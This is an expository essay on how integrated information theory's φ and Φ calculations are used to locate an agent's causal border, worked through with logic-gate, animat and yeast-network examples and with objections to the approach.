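# Integrated information theory on what makes a set of elements one agent with a causal border

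## Why an agent needs a border, and how the border is usually assumed

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a mathematical theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. Part of its mathematics identifies which sets of interacting parts form a single causal whole. Researchers have since borrowed this method to work out where an agent stops and its environment starts. An agent here is an open system that takes in influences from an environment and acts on it. Bacteria and people are agents in this sense, and some simulated creatures may be. A causal border is the edge of such a system as determined by cause and effect alone.

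An agent needs a border because to act on an environment is to have something inside the agent cause something outside it, and that claim is indefinite until we specify which elements are inside. The same physical events can count as different actions depending on where the border is. For example, when a bacterium swims towards sugar, swimming is something the agent does if the flagella (the whip-like tails that propel the bacterium) are part of the agent. If the agent is only the chemistry inside the cell, the flagella are part of its environment, and its action is to push them.

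Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, argues that we also need to be able to identify an agent over time. Goals appear, if at all, in sequences of actions and perceptions, and we can attribute a sequence to an entity only if we can tell that it is the same entity throughout. Biehl studied networks of variables that change step by step according to fixed probabilities, and concluded that the field had no accepted formal way to find the entities in them.

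### The assumed border

Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) complain in *A macro agent and its actions* that when scientists describe the biological or informational properties of part of a larger system, they typically take the boundaries of that part for granted. Two of the four works they cite come from their own circle, which is a little odd. One is *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), by Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, which set out that year's version of IIT. The other is *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), an essay by Albantakis.

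Some of the four are probably cited as sources of the complaint. Albantakis had already made it in almost the same words in the 2017 essay, and gave a reason from physics. Physical laws describe how a whole system changes over time, and they apply equally on both sides of any line drawn around an agent. The essay cites *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), in which Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues looked at how immunologists, evolutionary biologists and researchers who study early cells define an individual. They found that almost all the definitions begin with a set of members and call everything else the environment. They wanted to infer individuals from measurements instead, though they admit that they do not explain how to find the best system and environment variables.

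The fourth work, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), clearly assumes a border. It defines meaningful information as the information about its environment that a system needs in order to keep existing. The test is whether scrambling the correlations between the system and its environment makes the system less able to keep existing. A bird that has hidden food around a forest has meaningful information, because it is more likely to die if moved to a random forest, where its memories no longer match the hiding places. A rock has hardly any, because it lasts about as long if moved to another field. The method takes the borders of the bird and the rock as given, since its first step is to suppose that the world divides into a system and an environment.

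Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the division a "subjective" choice of the scientist. They suggest that one could instead search for the division that gives the most meaningful information, but they leave this to future work. The assumption matters little for their own purpose. However, because their measure takes the division as given, it cannot, as it stands, be evidence about where the bird ends. It is harder to say whether the 2014 version of IIT belongs on the list, since its procedure compares many possible borders but begins from elements that a modeller has chosen.

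### Three conditions for agency

In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, proposed a definition in which the border is one of the things to be explained. They set three conditions, which they take to be necessary and jointly sufficient. Individuality requires that the system itself, without help from an observer, makes the distinction between itself and its surroundings. Interactional asymmetry requires that the system is an active source of what passes between it and the environment. Normativity requires that the system regulates this exchange by some norm of its own, so that it can fail by its own standard. (A planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.) Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

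| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming up a food gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asymmetry gave them the most trouble. They first considered requiring that the agent supply the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird is acting even though the wind supplies nearly all the energy. They then considered a statistical test of whether changes inside the agent precede and predict changes outside it. But a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in almost the same way except for a split second. They settled on a weaker condition than either, that an agent sometimes changes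 the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. The diver meets this condition by using leg muscles to go from solid ground into free fall, after which gravity can produce the rest of the movement.

Asymmetry and norms depend on individuality, because they need an individual to belong to. Barandiaran and colleagues also argue that an observer cannot supply that individuality. A desk, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If agents got their borders in the same way, every agent would need an observer to draw its border. That observer would also be an agent and would need another observer, and so on without end. This regress is a problem for anyone who wants to know what makes something an agent, but much less of one for a scientist who only needs a workable model and can draw the border by hand.

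Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, accept the three conditions as a starting point but object to the order. They suggest that all three may arise at the same moment in living things, in which case one cannot settle individuality before the other two. Whichever view is right, IIT's mathematics directly addresses only individuality. It contains nothing that corresponds to a norm, and it bears on asymmetry only indirectly, through an analysis of what caused an action.

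### Elements, states and interventions

Calculating a border requires a model, and the models in this field are very simple. An element is a basic part with at least two states that an experimenter can observe and set, such as a switch, which is open or closed. The state of a system is the list of its elements' states at one moment. If 1 means closed and 0 means open, three switches that are closed, open and closed are in state 101. Time moves in steps. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after the experimenter sets the system to each possible present state. For example, a lamp wired behind two switches in a row lights up with probability 1 after both switches are closed, and with probability 0 after any other setting.

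An intervention sets an element to a state, whereas an observation only records the state that the element happened to take. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation marks the difference with the word "do", so that P(s′ | do(s)) is the probability of next state s′ after someone has set the system to s. In the models that Albantakis and colleagues use, the next state depends only on the present one, and elements do not influence each other within a single step. The probability of a whole next state is then the product of the probabilities for its n elements:

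P(s′ | do(s)) = P(s′₁ | do(s)) × P(s′₂ | do(s)) × … × P(s′ₙ | do(s))

This formula includes present states that the system would never reach if left alone, so observation cannot supply all the numbers. Each additional two-state element doubles the work, and a model with nine has 512 present states to go through.

The usual test subject is an animat, a simulated creature with sensors, motors and a small evolved network of logic gates. Albantakis and colleagues studied one that is three units wide and lives in a world 16 units wide and 36 high. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and the animat has to catch those of size 3 and 6 and avoid those of size 4 and 5. It has two sensors, each of which switches on when a block is directly above it at any height. Three internal elements, A, B and C, influence one another and drive two motors. Motor state 10 moves the animat left, 01 moves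 it right, and 00 and 11 keep it still. The sensor readings at a single step do not reveal a block's size and direction, so the network has to combine readings over several steps. A program produced the wiring by mutating networks and selecting the better performers over many generations, and this animat handles 97.7% of blocks correctly.

Animats suit the border problem because the researcher knows every rule and can set every element, so a failure to find the border cannot be due to missing data. Even here, the question is still open. Seven elements can form 127 different sets, counting single elements and the whole, and the programmer's decision to draw a body three units wide does not settle which set, if any, is the agent.

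### Why watching the system is not enough

Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017) argue in *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* that we cannot find the border by recording the system, no matter how long the recording. They argue that this holds whether we describe the system's dynamics or measure the information its parts share.

Marshall and colleagues base their case against dynamics on the fact that living things are open. Matter and influence constantly cross any line drawn around a cell, and the rules that determine its next state don't distinguish inside from outside. A full record shows what happened at each step but not what caused it, so it cannot separate a system's control over itself from the control its surroundings have over it. Marshall and colleagues grant that information theory can describe an individual once somebody has established that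 there is one, but they deny that it explains how individuals come about.

Suppose that two elements, A and B, each copy the same sensor. They match perfectly in any recording, so a method that groups elements by correlation would put them together. But if someone sets A by hand, B does not respond, because neither element influences the other. Correlation can also miss an influence that does exist. An element that stays off throughout the recording correlates with nothing, yet switching it on might change everything downstream. Albantakis makes the general point that a network's wiring produces correlations of its own, which can hide or exaggerate what a given mechanism does.

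This seems right, and it shows that raw correlations are a poor guide to causes, but it does not show that interventions are enough to yield a border. Someone who has all the transition probabilities of the animat knows exactly which elements influence which, including how the world affects the sensors and how the motors affect the world. Those influences alone do not determine which elements belong to the agent, so placing the border requires a further rule. The approach is also hard to apply, because, as Marshall and colleagues acknowledge, it needs either a great deal of data from interventions or a good existing model, and suitable models of living systems are scarce.

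Marshall and colleagues have a good reason for wanting a rule for drawing the border, because people who draw it by eye don't ask whether each part belongs inside. Biologists normally assume that a cell's membrane is part of the cell. Marshall and colleagues think a causal analysis of a sufficiently detailed model might confirm this, or might instead show that the membrane is a helpful condition in the cell's surroundings.

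### What IIT is, and what it has to do with agency

IIT was built to explain conscious experience, not agents. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a proposal that Tononi and Gerald Edelman made in the late 1990s. They proposed that every conscious experience is both a unified whole and one of a vast number of possible experiences, and that the brain activity behind it should show the same two features. The 2014 version begins with axioms, statements about experience that Oizumi and colleagues regard as self-evident, and turns each into a requirement on physical systems. Experience is unified, so the elements behind it must form a set that loses something however one cuts it. The amount lost at the set's weakest cut is written Φ ("big phi"). Experience also has definite limits, so only one of several overlapping sets can count, and that is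 the set with the most Φ.

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) kept this plan in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* but replaced much of the mathematics. They also changed the symbols, which can confuse readers comparing papers. In the 2023 version, φ_s ("system phi") is used to select the set, while Φ is a total over the selected set's internal causal structure and represents the quantity of consciousness. The 2020 animat study and the 2017 work on biological autonomy both use the 2014 version.

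One can judge the use of IIT for agency separately from its claims about consciousness. The calculation uses transition probabilities and a present state to identify sets of elements. IIT also claims that the selected set has an experience, but someone who finds that claim absurd can still ask whether the calculation draws sensible borders.

In the original theory, the rule that only one of several overlapping sets can count rests on the claim that experience has definite limits. Anyone who leaves experience out, however, needs another reason to believe that a physical system has just one border. Biehl also points out that the developers of IIT had neural networks in mind, the insides of agents, and did not design the theory to find agents in a wider world. Nobody has yet computed Φ for a real physical system, as Barrett and colleagues stress, so the evidence about borders comes from models.

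IIT's rule for placing an agent's border is one of four in the current literature. It draws the border around the set of elements whose causal power over itself is hardest to divide into separate parts. A second approach, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston popularized, looks for a statistical screen, meaning a layer of variables that, once known, leaves the inside with no further information about the outside. Aguilera and colleagues use IIT's own measures but describe the border as a loop that opens and closes, including parts of the environment while the agent engages with them and excluding them afterwards. The fourth approach treats the border as an observer's choice, justified only by what it helps the observer explain or predict.

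## IIT's account of causes inside a system: specificity, composition and irreducibility

In the 2014 version of IIT, the first step in finding a border is to work out what causes what inside a candidate system, which is any set of elements that might be a single entity. The analysis covers each element and every combination of elements. IIT calls a subset a mechanism if its causes and effects within the candidate system are irreducible, meaning that every way of cutting the subset into parts removes some causal constraint. A single element can also be a mechanism. Since it has no parts, the only possible cut separates it from whatever it constrains.

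### What a subset constrains

Albantakis and colleagues analyze one candidate system, made up of the three internal elements of the animat's network, A, B and C. They analyze it in one state, (1,0,1), in which A and C are on and B is off. At that moment both sensors are off and the motors are in state 10. The 2014 procedure treats the sensors and motors as background conditions and holds them in these states throughout, so that any variation comes from A, B and C.

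This is awkward for causes, since a sensor that is off now may have been on a step earlier. To find causes in IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues instead use the present state to work out how probable each earlier state of the background was, and average over those probabilities.

IIT assigns the same probability to every earlier state of the candidate system, which is 1/8 for three two-state elements. A recording of the animat would show some states much more often than others, but Albantakis and Tononi (2019) argue in *Causal Composition* that the analysis should ignore these frequencies because they depend on external factors and are not available to the system itself. A simpler reason for equal probabilities is that they let the analysis measure what the wiring does regardless of the inputs it usually receives.

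The next step is to compute, for each subset, how its present state constrains other elements. Call the subset X and its present state x, and let Z be the elements whose next or previous state is in question. The effect repertoire gives the probability of each possible next state of Z after someone has set X to x:

π(z⁺ | x) = P(z₁⁺ | do(x)) × P(z₂⁺ | do(x)) × …

Here z⁺ is a possible next state of Z, and z₁⁺ and z₂⁺ are the next states of its first and second elements. Each factor is an average, with equal weights, over all states of the candidate system's elements outside X. Multiplying the factors avoids attributing to X a correlation that comes from those outside elements. For example, if two elements of Z both copy an element W outside X, their next states always match because of W. Multiplying separate probabilities amounts to giving each element of Z its own random input from W, so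 their next states no longer have to match.

The cause repertoire does the same for the previous state of Z:

π(z⁻ | x) = (1/K) × P(z⁻ | x₁) × P(z⁻ | x₂) × …

Here z⁻ is a possible previous state of Z, and x₁ and x₂ are the present states of the first and second elements of X. Bayes' rule gives each factor from the transition probabilities and the equal starting probabilities. Dividing by K, the sum of the products over all previous states of Z, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

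### Specificity

Causal specificity is how narrowly a present state limits its possible causes and effects. For example, an AND gate turns on only if both of its inputs were on. The inputs have four possible earlier states, each with probability 1/4. If the gate is on, both inputs must have been on, so the probability of that state rises from 1/4 to 1, a gain of log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits. If the gate is off, three input states remain possible, each with probability 1/3, and the gain for any one of them is only log₂(1/3 ÷ 1/4) ≈ 0.415 bits.

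The same gate is therefore much more specific about its causes in one state than in the other, which is why IIT analyses a system state by state. The result also depends heavily on the equal starting probabilities. If each input were independently on 90% of the time and we used those frequencies instead, finding the gate on would yield only 0.3 bits, even though the gate itself would be the same.

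In *What Caused What?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2019) compare logic gates that go through the same events, in which two inputs are on and the gate is on one step later. The strength of the cause is 2 bits for an AND gate. It is only 0.415 bits for an OR gate, which needs just one input on, because three earlier input states could have turned the gate on. For a gate that turns on when its inputs agree, it is 1 bit, because the inputs could have been both on or both off.

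### Irreducibility and the formula for φ

Suppose both inputs to an AND gate are on. Together they make it certain that the gate will be on at the next step. If we cut one input by replacing it with a coin flip, the probability that the gate will be on falls to 1/2, a loss of log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit. Cutting both inputs would lower the probability to 1/4, a loss of 2 bits. IIT uses the smaller loss, so the pair has 1 bit of irreducible effect.

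Now suppose instead that one element copies the first input and another copies the second. The two inputs together still determine the next state of both elements, but so do the two links taken separately. Cutting between the links therefore loses nothing, and the pair of inputs has no effect beyond those of its members. The same is true of an OR gate with both inputs on, but for a different reason. Either input is enough to turn the gate on, so cutting one makes no difference.

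The rule that the weakest cut counts follows from what IIT means by a whole. If some cut divides a subset into parts without changing its causal powers, the parts were not acting jointly. Without this rule, a subset made of two unrelated halves would look unified if the cut went through the middle of one half.

The full quantity for a mechanism is small phi, φ:

φ(x) = min over cause and effect { max over Z { min over ψ { D[π(Z | x), π_ψ(Z | x)] } } }

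It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- ψ is one way of cutting X and Z into parts, and π_ψ(Z | x) is the repertoire after that cut.
- D measures the difference between the repertoire before the cut and after it.
- The inner minimum picks the cut that makes the least difference.
- The maximum picks the set Z over which the remaining constraint is greatest. IIT calls this set the purview of the mechanism, and there is one purview for causes and one for effects.
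- The outer minimum takes the smaller of the two results, so a subset with irreducible causes but no irreducible effects gets φ = 0.

The outer minimum can exclude a subset that looks like a good candidate. In *What Caused What?*, Albantakis and colleagues describe a network of two gates, an OR and an AND, each receiving input from itself and the other. The OR gate is on and the AND gate is off. On the effect side, the OR gate being on guarantees that it will stay on, and the AND gate being off guarantees that it will stay off, so a cut between them loses nothing. On the cause side, the pair gives a probability of 1/2 that the previous state was the same, whereas the two gates taken separately give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the cut loses 0.17 bits.

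Their analysis is about the causes of particular events and scores the two directions separately, so the pair keeps its joint cause. The same pair is not a mechanism under the formula for φ. The requirement makes sense if one wants parts that both respond to the rest of the system and influence it, but irreducibility alone does not imply it.

### Why the measure of difference changed

The formula leaves open how to measure D. Oizumi and colleagues used a distance between the two whole probability distributions, which depends on how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanism Integrated Information*, introduced a replacement for mechanisms, and IIT 4.0 adopted it. The new measure looks at one specific state instead of the whole distribution. On the effect side it is

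φ_e = π(z⁺ | x) × log₂[π(z⁺ | x) ÷ π_ψ(z⁺ | x)]

with a negative result counted as zero. The logarithm gives how far the intact mechanism raises the probability of z⁺ compared with the cut one. The factor in front, called selectivity, is the probability of z⁺ itself. On the cause side, the selectivity factor is the probability of the earlier state given the present one, while the ratio compares how probable the earlier state makes the present one before and after the cut.

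When an AND gate is on, selectivity is 1 and the result is still 2. When the gate is off, the result depends on the purview. Over both inputs, each possible state has a probability of 1/3, so the result is 1/3 × 0.415 = 0.138. Over one input, the probability that it was off is 2/3, so the result is 2/3 × 0.415 = 0.277. The purview is therefore a single input, and the two inputs tie because they are interchangeable.

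The selectivity factor also lowers the score when we include elements that the mechanism does not constrain. If a mechanism completely fixes the next state of one element, the score is 1. If we add one unconstrained element, the most probable joint state has a probability of 1/2 and the score drops to 0.5. Adding a second such element halves the score again. Ordinary measures of information would stay at 1 bit in both cases.

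Albantakis and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the change in IIT 4.0. They argue that an experience is the way it is, so the formula for it should not leave room for choice. They list three properties that a measure should have, and only one measure has all three. It should be zero only if the system makes no difference. It should rise when one adds fully constrained elements and fall when one adds unconstrained ones. It should also concern a specific state.

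Three properties uniquely determine this measure, so it improves on a distance that the developers could have swapped for another. But the case for the measure is only as strong as the case for those properties. Albantakis and colleagues say the properties also have independent justification, which someone who uses IIT only to find borders would have to rely on.

The mathematics is still changing. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2026) added a requirement that a whole system must leave open some alternatives to the state it specifies. A deterministic system leaves none, so it scores zero. A single element that stays in its state with probability p reaches its highest score, 0.427, at p = 0.744. The revision changes the measure for whole systems but not the one for mechanisms, so the AND-gate figures still hold. But if we take the animat's core as three deterministic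 elements, its system-level score under the new rule is zero.

### Composition in the animat's core

Composition is the principle that combinations of elements, as well as single elements, can have their own causes and effects. The animat's core has seven subsets. Albantakis and colleagues find that when the core is in state (1,0,1), five of these subsets are mechanisms: A, B, C, AC and BC.

The pair AB has a joint effect but no joint cause, so its φ is 0. A being on makes it certain that B will be on at the next step, and B being off makes it 75% likely that C will be on. Together, these states make it certain that both B and C will be on, which is more than the two constraints give when we treat them separately. A's state constrains the earlier state of C, and B's state constrains the earlier state of A. AB has no joint cause because cutting the pair into these two links does not change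 the probabilities of the earlier states.

The triple ABC is reducible on the effect side. A alone determines the next state of B, and B and C together determine the next states of A and C. Cutting A away from BC therefore loses nothing, even though the three elements together determine the whole next state. This doesn't rule out ABC as a single entity, because the test for an entity cuts the connections of the candidate system and checks what happens to the whole list of mechanisms.

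Marshall and colleagues did the same kind of survey on a published model of the protein network that regulates cell division in fission yeast. They left out one protein that sends signals to the others but receives none, and analysed the other eight in the state that ends the division cycle. Of the 255 possible subsets, 49 are mechanisms, including all eight single proteins. The average φ is 0.21 for the single proteins and 0.05 for the combinations, so most joint constraints in this network are weak.

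Earlier researchers had found four control proteins in this model. If an experimenter holds these four in their final states, the network reaches its normal end state from any starting point. Even so, the group's φ is zero, so it is not a mechanism. A group of three proteins that partly overlaps with the four does form a mechanism, with φ = 0.15, and its most probable effect is to put the four control proteins into the required states. The four are good targets for outside intervention, but within the network they mainly receive effects rather than produce them. The model omits most of what happens in a real yeast cell, and a fuller one would probably have more mechanisms.

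### Systems with the same dynamics and different composition

Two familiar kinds of description can cover a network completely without mentioning its mechanisms. A reductionist description lists each element and its update rule, while a holistic description lists the states of the whole network and which state follows which. Both allow perfect prediction when the network is deterministic, but Albantakis and Tononi argue that neither is enough to understand how the network works.

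Albantakis and Tononi examined all 40,320 networks of three two-state elements in which every state has exactly one predecessor and one successor. In 5,040 of these, the network passes through all eight possible states before it repeats, so their dynamics are the same apart from the labels on the states. They then measured how much irreducible constraint the subsets of each network specify. They used a simplified φ that adds the values for causes and effects instead of taking the smaller, and replaced IIT's special measure of difference with a standard one from information theory.

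The results vary a good deal. Two of their examples, both in state (0,1,1), are near opposite ends of the range:

| | Simple network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|
| Update rules | Two elements each copy or invert a single input | Every element depends on all three |
| Total constraint on causes | 3.92 bits | 6.66 bits |
| Total constraint on effects | 3.19 bits | 3.77 bits |
| Smallest subset that correctly fixes B's next state | ABC | AC |

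In the simple network, C alone makes it 75% likely that B will be off, though B will in fact be on. In the complex network, each pair of elements determines the next state of one element.

Albantakis and Tononi also compared each of the 40,320 networks with the one that runs through the same states in reverse. More than half of the pairs differ in total constraint, system-level integration or both. Reversing the parts of such a network does not generally make it run backwards, because the backward sequence needs different gates and wiring.

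In another example, three elements, A, B and C, stand for an agent and a fourth, E, for its environment. The four cycle through all 16 possible states. On a simplified measure of system-level integration, ABC scores highest in every state. Albantakis and Tononi then rearranged the order of the states, keeping a single loop of 16. B now switches on and off regardless of the other elements, and ACE scores highest in 11 of the 16 states (leaving aside single elements). We therefore can't identify which elements lie inside the agent's border from a description that treats the two loops as the same.

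A defender of holism can reasonably reply that the description should keep the labels. The two loops differ if it records which elements are on in each state. IIT itself uses only this labelled description, since every φ value is calculated from the transition probabilities. So the study counts against only the form of holism that discards the labels. If the labels are kept, the remaining objection is that the description does not pick out the important subsets without an added rule.

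*What Caused What?*, by Albantakis and colleagues, makes a similar case against reductionism using a "dot detector", a gate that turns on if exactly one of its three inputs is on. Suppose that the third input is on and the other two are off, so the gate turns on. The cause is the whole pattern of one on and two off. Taken alone, the third input being on lowers the probability that the gate will turn on from 3/8 to 1/4, because the gate then stays off if either of the other inputs is on. An account that allowed only single elements to be causes would get this wrong. However, a reductionist who writes down the gate's rule has already included all three inputs and will never mispredict the gate.

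### Are joint constraints redundant?

The most serious objection to composition is that it seems to count the same facts several times. In the animat's core, A and C together determine the next state of all three elements. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can work out from them what A alone does to B, or what B and C do together, yet composition lists these as further mechanisms.

Albantakis and colleagues accept that some of the information is redundant for an outside investigator, but they reply that the investigator has to make an inference, which requires a mechanism. Albantakis and Tononi describe this as the difference between implicit and explicit information. The next state of B is implicit in the next state of the whole network, but explicit within the network only if some subset irreducibly specifies B's state and nothing more. They also point out that when two elements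 each raise the probability of the same effect, the second is redundant as a predictor but still makes a difference, and IIT counts both.

The second point seems correct, since if two people push a car and either could have moved it, it would be strange to say that only one of them was pushing. The argument about inference is harder to assess, because it assumes that there is a point of view inside the network from which information can be available or missing. That assumption is natural in a theory of consciousness, but it needs a defence in a theory of borders, because no part of the animat uses the list of mechanisms, and each gate only responds to its inputs. The two sides disagree about whether a joint constraint is something over and above the rules that produce it. No experiment on the network could settle this, because they agree about what would happen under any intervention.

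How much composition matters for borders depends on the version of IIT. In the 2014 version, the system-level score measures how much a cut changes the list of mechanisms, so leaving out the joint mechanisms could change which set of elements scores highest. In the 2023 version, IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues first select the set, using only the causes and effects of each candidate system as a whole, and then list its mechanisms. Someone who rejects composition could therefore still accept the 2023 version's border.

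## IIT's account of how a set of elements earns a border

A set of elements can contain many mechanisms without being one entity, as when it consists of two unconnected networks. IIT therefore applies the test of irreducibility again, this time to the whole set. We cut the set at its weakest point and measure what it loses. A set that loses nothing is not a single entity. Otherwise, we compare its loss with those of overlapping sets and draw the border around the set with the largest loss.

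### The 2014 formula

In the 2014 version, a cut divides the elements into two groups and replaces the signals from one group to the other with random noise, leaving signals in the opposite direction intact. In *System Integrated Information* (2022), Marshall, Grasso and colleagues explain why one-way cuts are necessary. If one part of a system receives signals but sends none back, a two-way cut would still do damage, because the part would stop responding to the rest. Cutting only in the direction from that part to the rest does no damage, which shows that the part contributes nothing to the others. Oizumi and colleagues compare such a part to an employee who transcribes recordings of a company's board meetings. The board affects the employee, but the employee can give no feedback and so is not an integral part of the board.

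The score of a candidate system in state s is

Φ(s) = min over Ψ { D[C(s), C_Ψ(s)] }

Here C(s) is the cause-effect structure, the full list of mechanisms with their causes, effects and φ values. Ψ is a one-way cut, and C_Ψ(s) is the list that remains after the cut. D is the total φ that must be moved to turn the first list into the second, weighted by the distance between the old and new causes and effects. If a cut destroys a mechanism, all of its φ has to move to a point that represents no constraint. In one three-element example, Oizumi and colleagues find six mechanisms. The cut that makes the least difference blocks the signals from A and B to C, and it leaves only two of the six mechanisms.

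### The 2023 formula

IIT 4.0 does not compare lists of mechanisms to find the border. It first picks out one next state and one previous state for the candidate as a whole. The chosen next state, s′ₑ, is the one with the highest value of

p(s̄ | s) × log₂[p(s̄ | s) ÷ p(s̄)]

where s̄ is a possible next state and p(s̄) is its average probability over all present states. This quantity is the system's intrinsic information about s̄. A similar calculation gives the previous state, s′_c. We then measure how much a cut θ weakens the connection between the present state and each of these:

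φₑ(s, θ) = pₑ(s′ₑ | s) × log₂[pₑ(s′ₑ | s) ÷ pₑ^θ(s′ₑ | s)]

φ_c(s, θ) = p_c(s′_c | s) × log₂[p_c(s | s′_c) ÷ p_c^θ(s | s′_c)]

φ_s(s, θ) = min{φ_c(s, θ), φₑ(s, θ)}

The superscript θ marks a probability after the cut, and negative results count as zero. These formulas have the same form as the 2021 measure for single mechanisms.

The cuts are also more varied than in 2014. A cut can make more than two parts, and each part can lose its inputs, its outputs or both, so some cuts sever many more connections than others. Marshall and colleagues prove that a cut can lose at most one bit for each possible connection that it severs. Comparing raw losses would therefore favour cuts that sever very little. To correct for this, IIT 4.0 chooses the cut θ′ with the smallest loss per possible connection, and then reports the whole loss at that cut:

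θ′ = the θ that minimises φ_s(s, θ) ÷ N(θ)

φ_s(s) = φ_s(s, θ′)

N(θ) is the number of possible connections that the cut θ severs. Suppose one cut loses 0.3 bits over three connections and another loses 0.4 bits over eight. The second has the smaller loss per connection (0.05 against 0.1), so the system's score is 0.4 bits.

This is slightly at odds with Albantakis and colleagues' reason for using the weakest cut, which is a "principle of minimal existence" that nothing exists more than the least it exists. Taken literally, the principle would give 0.3. They reply that normalising makes the comparison between cuts fair. That is sensible, but normalising also means that the score is not always the least a system can lose.

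Marshall and colleagues show how the connections affect the result in three networks of four noisy elements:

| Network | Weakest cut | φ_s | φ_s as a share of intrinsic information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical, with no obvious weak point | Between two pairs, in both directions | 0.339 | 48.1% |
| Three tightly linked elements and one loosely linked | From the loose element to the other three | 0.063 | 10.0% |
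| Two tightly linked pairs | Between the pairs, in both directions | 0.148 | 21.2% |

The 2014 Φ corresponds to φ_s, not to the Φ of IIT 4.0. The newer Φ is the sum of the φ values of the selected set's mechanisms and of the overlaps among their causes and effects, so comparing it with a Φ from the 2020 animat study makes no sense.

### A border around two elements

A network of four elements is small enough to work through by hand. S is a sensor, M is a motor, and A and B lie between them:

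- A takes the exclusive-or of S and B, which means that it turns on if exactly one of them was on.
- B copies A.
- M copies B.
- S depends only on the environment, and we hold it at 0, following the 2014 convention for outside elements.

When S is 0, A copies B. Suppose that A is on and B is off. At the next step, A will certainly be off and B on. If we cut the link from A to B, B's next state becomes a coin flip, and the probability of the correct joint state falls from 1 to 1/2. The loss is log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit. If we instead cut the link from B to A, A's next state becomes a coin flip, and the loss is again 1 bit. No cut loses less than this, so the pair scores 1 bit on the effect side.

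Adding S to the set brings the score to zero, because no connection runs from A or B to S and a cut in that direction severs nothing. Adding M also brings the score to zero, because no connection runs from M to the others. If we remove A or B instead, the remaining element has no influence on its own next state, so it scores zero too. Four elements can form 15 sets, and only AB scores above zero, so the border falls around A and B.

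Oizumi and colleagues published a very similar loop, which they call a minimally conscious photodiode. It has a detector and a second element that stores the detector's last state. When exactly one of the detector's two outside inputs is on, each element copies the other, and the pair has a Φ of 1 on the 2014 scale.

The logic of A matters as well as the wiring. An exclusive-or gate passes on changes in B whether S is 0 or 1. If A were an AND gate, holding S at 0 would keep A at 0 whatever B did. Cutting the link from B would then change nothing, and the pair would score zero. With S at 1, the AND gate would copy B, and the pair would regain its border. A feedback loop therefore gives the pair a border only if it makes a difference in the present state.

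IIT's treatment of outside elements also matters and has changed more than once. Oizumi and colleagues fixed these elements at their actual past and present states. In 2022, Marshall and colleagues fixed them at their present states. IIT 4.0 still fixes them at their present states when evaluating effects, but averages over their possible earlier states when evaluating causes.

In the example, this makes the cause side depend on M. A's present state reveals B's earlier state only if we know what S was. M has copied B's earlier state, so A and M together reveal S, and the pair passes the test. If we delete M from the network, S is equally likely to have been on or off. A's present state then fits either earlier state of B, so cutting the link from B to A loses nothing on the cause side, and the pair scores zero. Whether A and B have a border therefore depends on an element outside the border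 that affects nothing inside it. This is odd because IIT is meant to make borders depend on what a system does to itself.

The latest revision of the formula, by Mayner and colleagues, gives a score of zero to any system that fully determines its own next state, as A and B do. If each link instead transmits correctly 90% of the time, the next state has a probability of 0.81. The revised score is then −log₂ 0.81 ≈ 0.30, and the border is in the same place as before.

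### Why sensors and motors fall outside

The example follows a general rule that only strongly connected sets can score above zero. In a strongly connected set, every element can reach every other through connections within the set. If a set is not strongly connected, some part of it either receives nothing from the rest or sends nothing to it. A one-way cut in the missing direction makes no difference, so the set scores zero.

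Albantakis and colleagues use this rule as a shortcut for the animat. The environment alone sets the animat's two sensors, and the two motors send nothing back to A, B and C. Of the 127 sets that the seven elements can form, 120 contain a sensor or a motor, so the rule excludes them without any calculation. The other seven are A, B, C and their combinations, and the border falls around A, B and C together. Albantakis and colleagues accept that the sensors and motors therefore "technically form part of the environment", which leaves the animat's integrated core as the autonomous entity.

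Most people would object that this core is not the creature, because the whole animat catches the blocks and the three core elements could not do so without sensors and motors. The reasoning that excludes the sensors and motors would also exclude a bacterium's flagella if they only received signals from the cell, so strictly speaking the bacterium would push its flagella but would not swim.

One reply is that IIT's entity and the ordinary creature are different things, and that we need both ideas. If an engineer replaced the animat's sensors with others that gave the same readings, A, B and C would still affect one another in the same way. This reply is a fair answer to the question of which part of a creature controls itself, but it is less helpful for identifying the creature's actions. For that, we need a further rule that assigns some sensors and motors to the core and excludes the rest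 of the world.

A second reply is that the result comes from the animat's wiring and need not hold for living things. IIT doesn't exclude elements just for being sensors, and the photodiode's detector is inside the border because the memory element feeds back to it. Human muscles contain stretch receptors that send signals to the nervous system, so the connection between arm and brain runs both ways. An animat's movements also change what its sensors pick up, but that loop runs through the environment. This reply has some force, but it means that the border of a real body depends on details of feedback that nobody has measured well enough to do the calculation.

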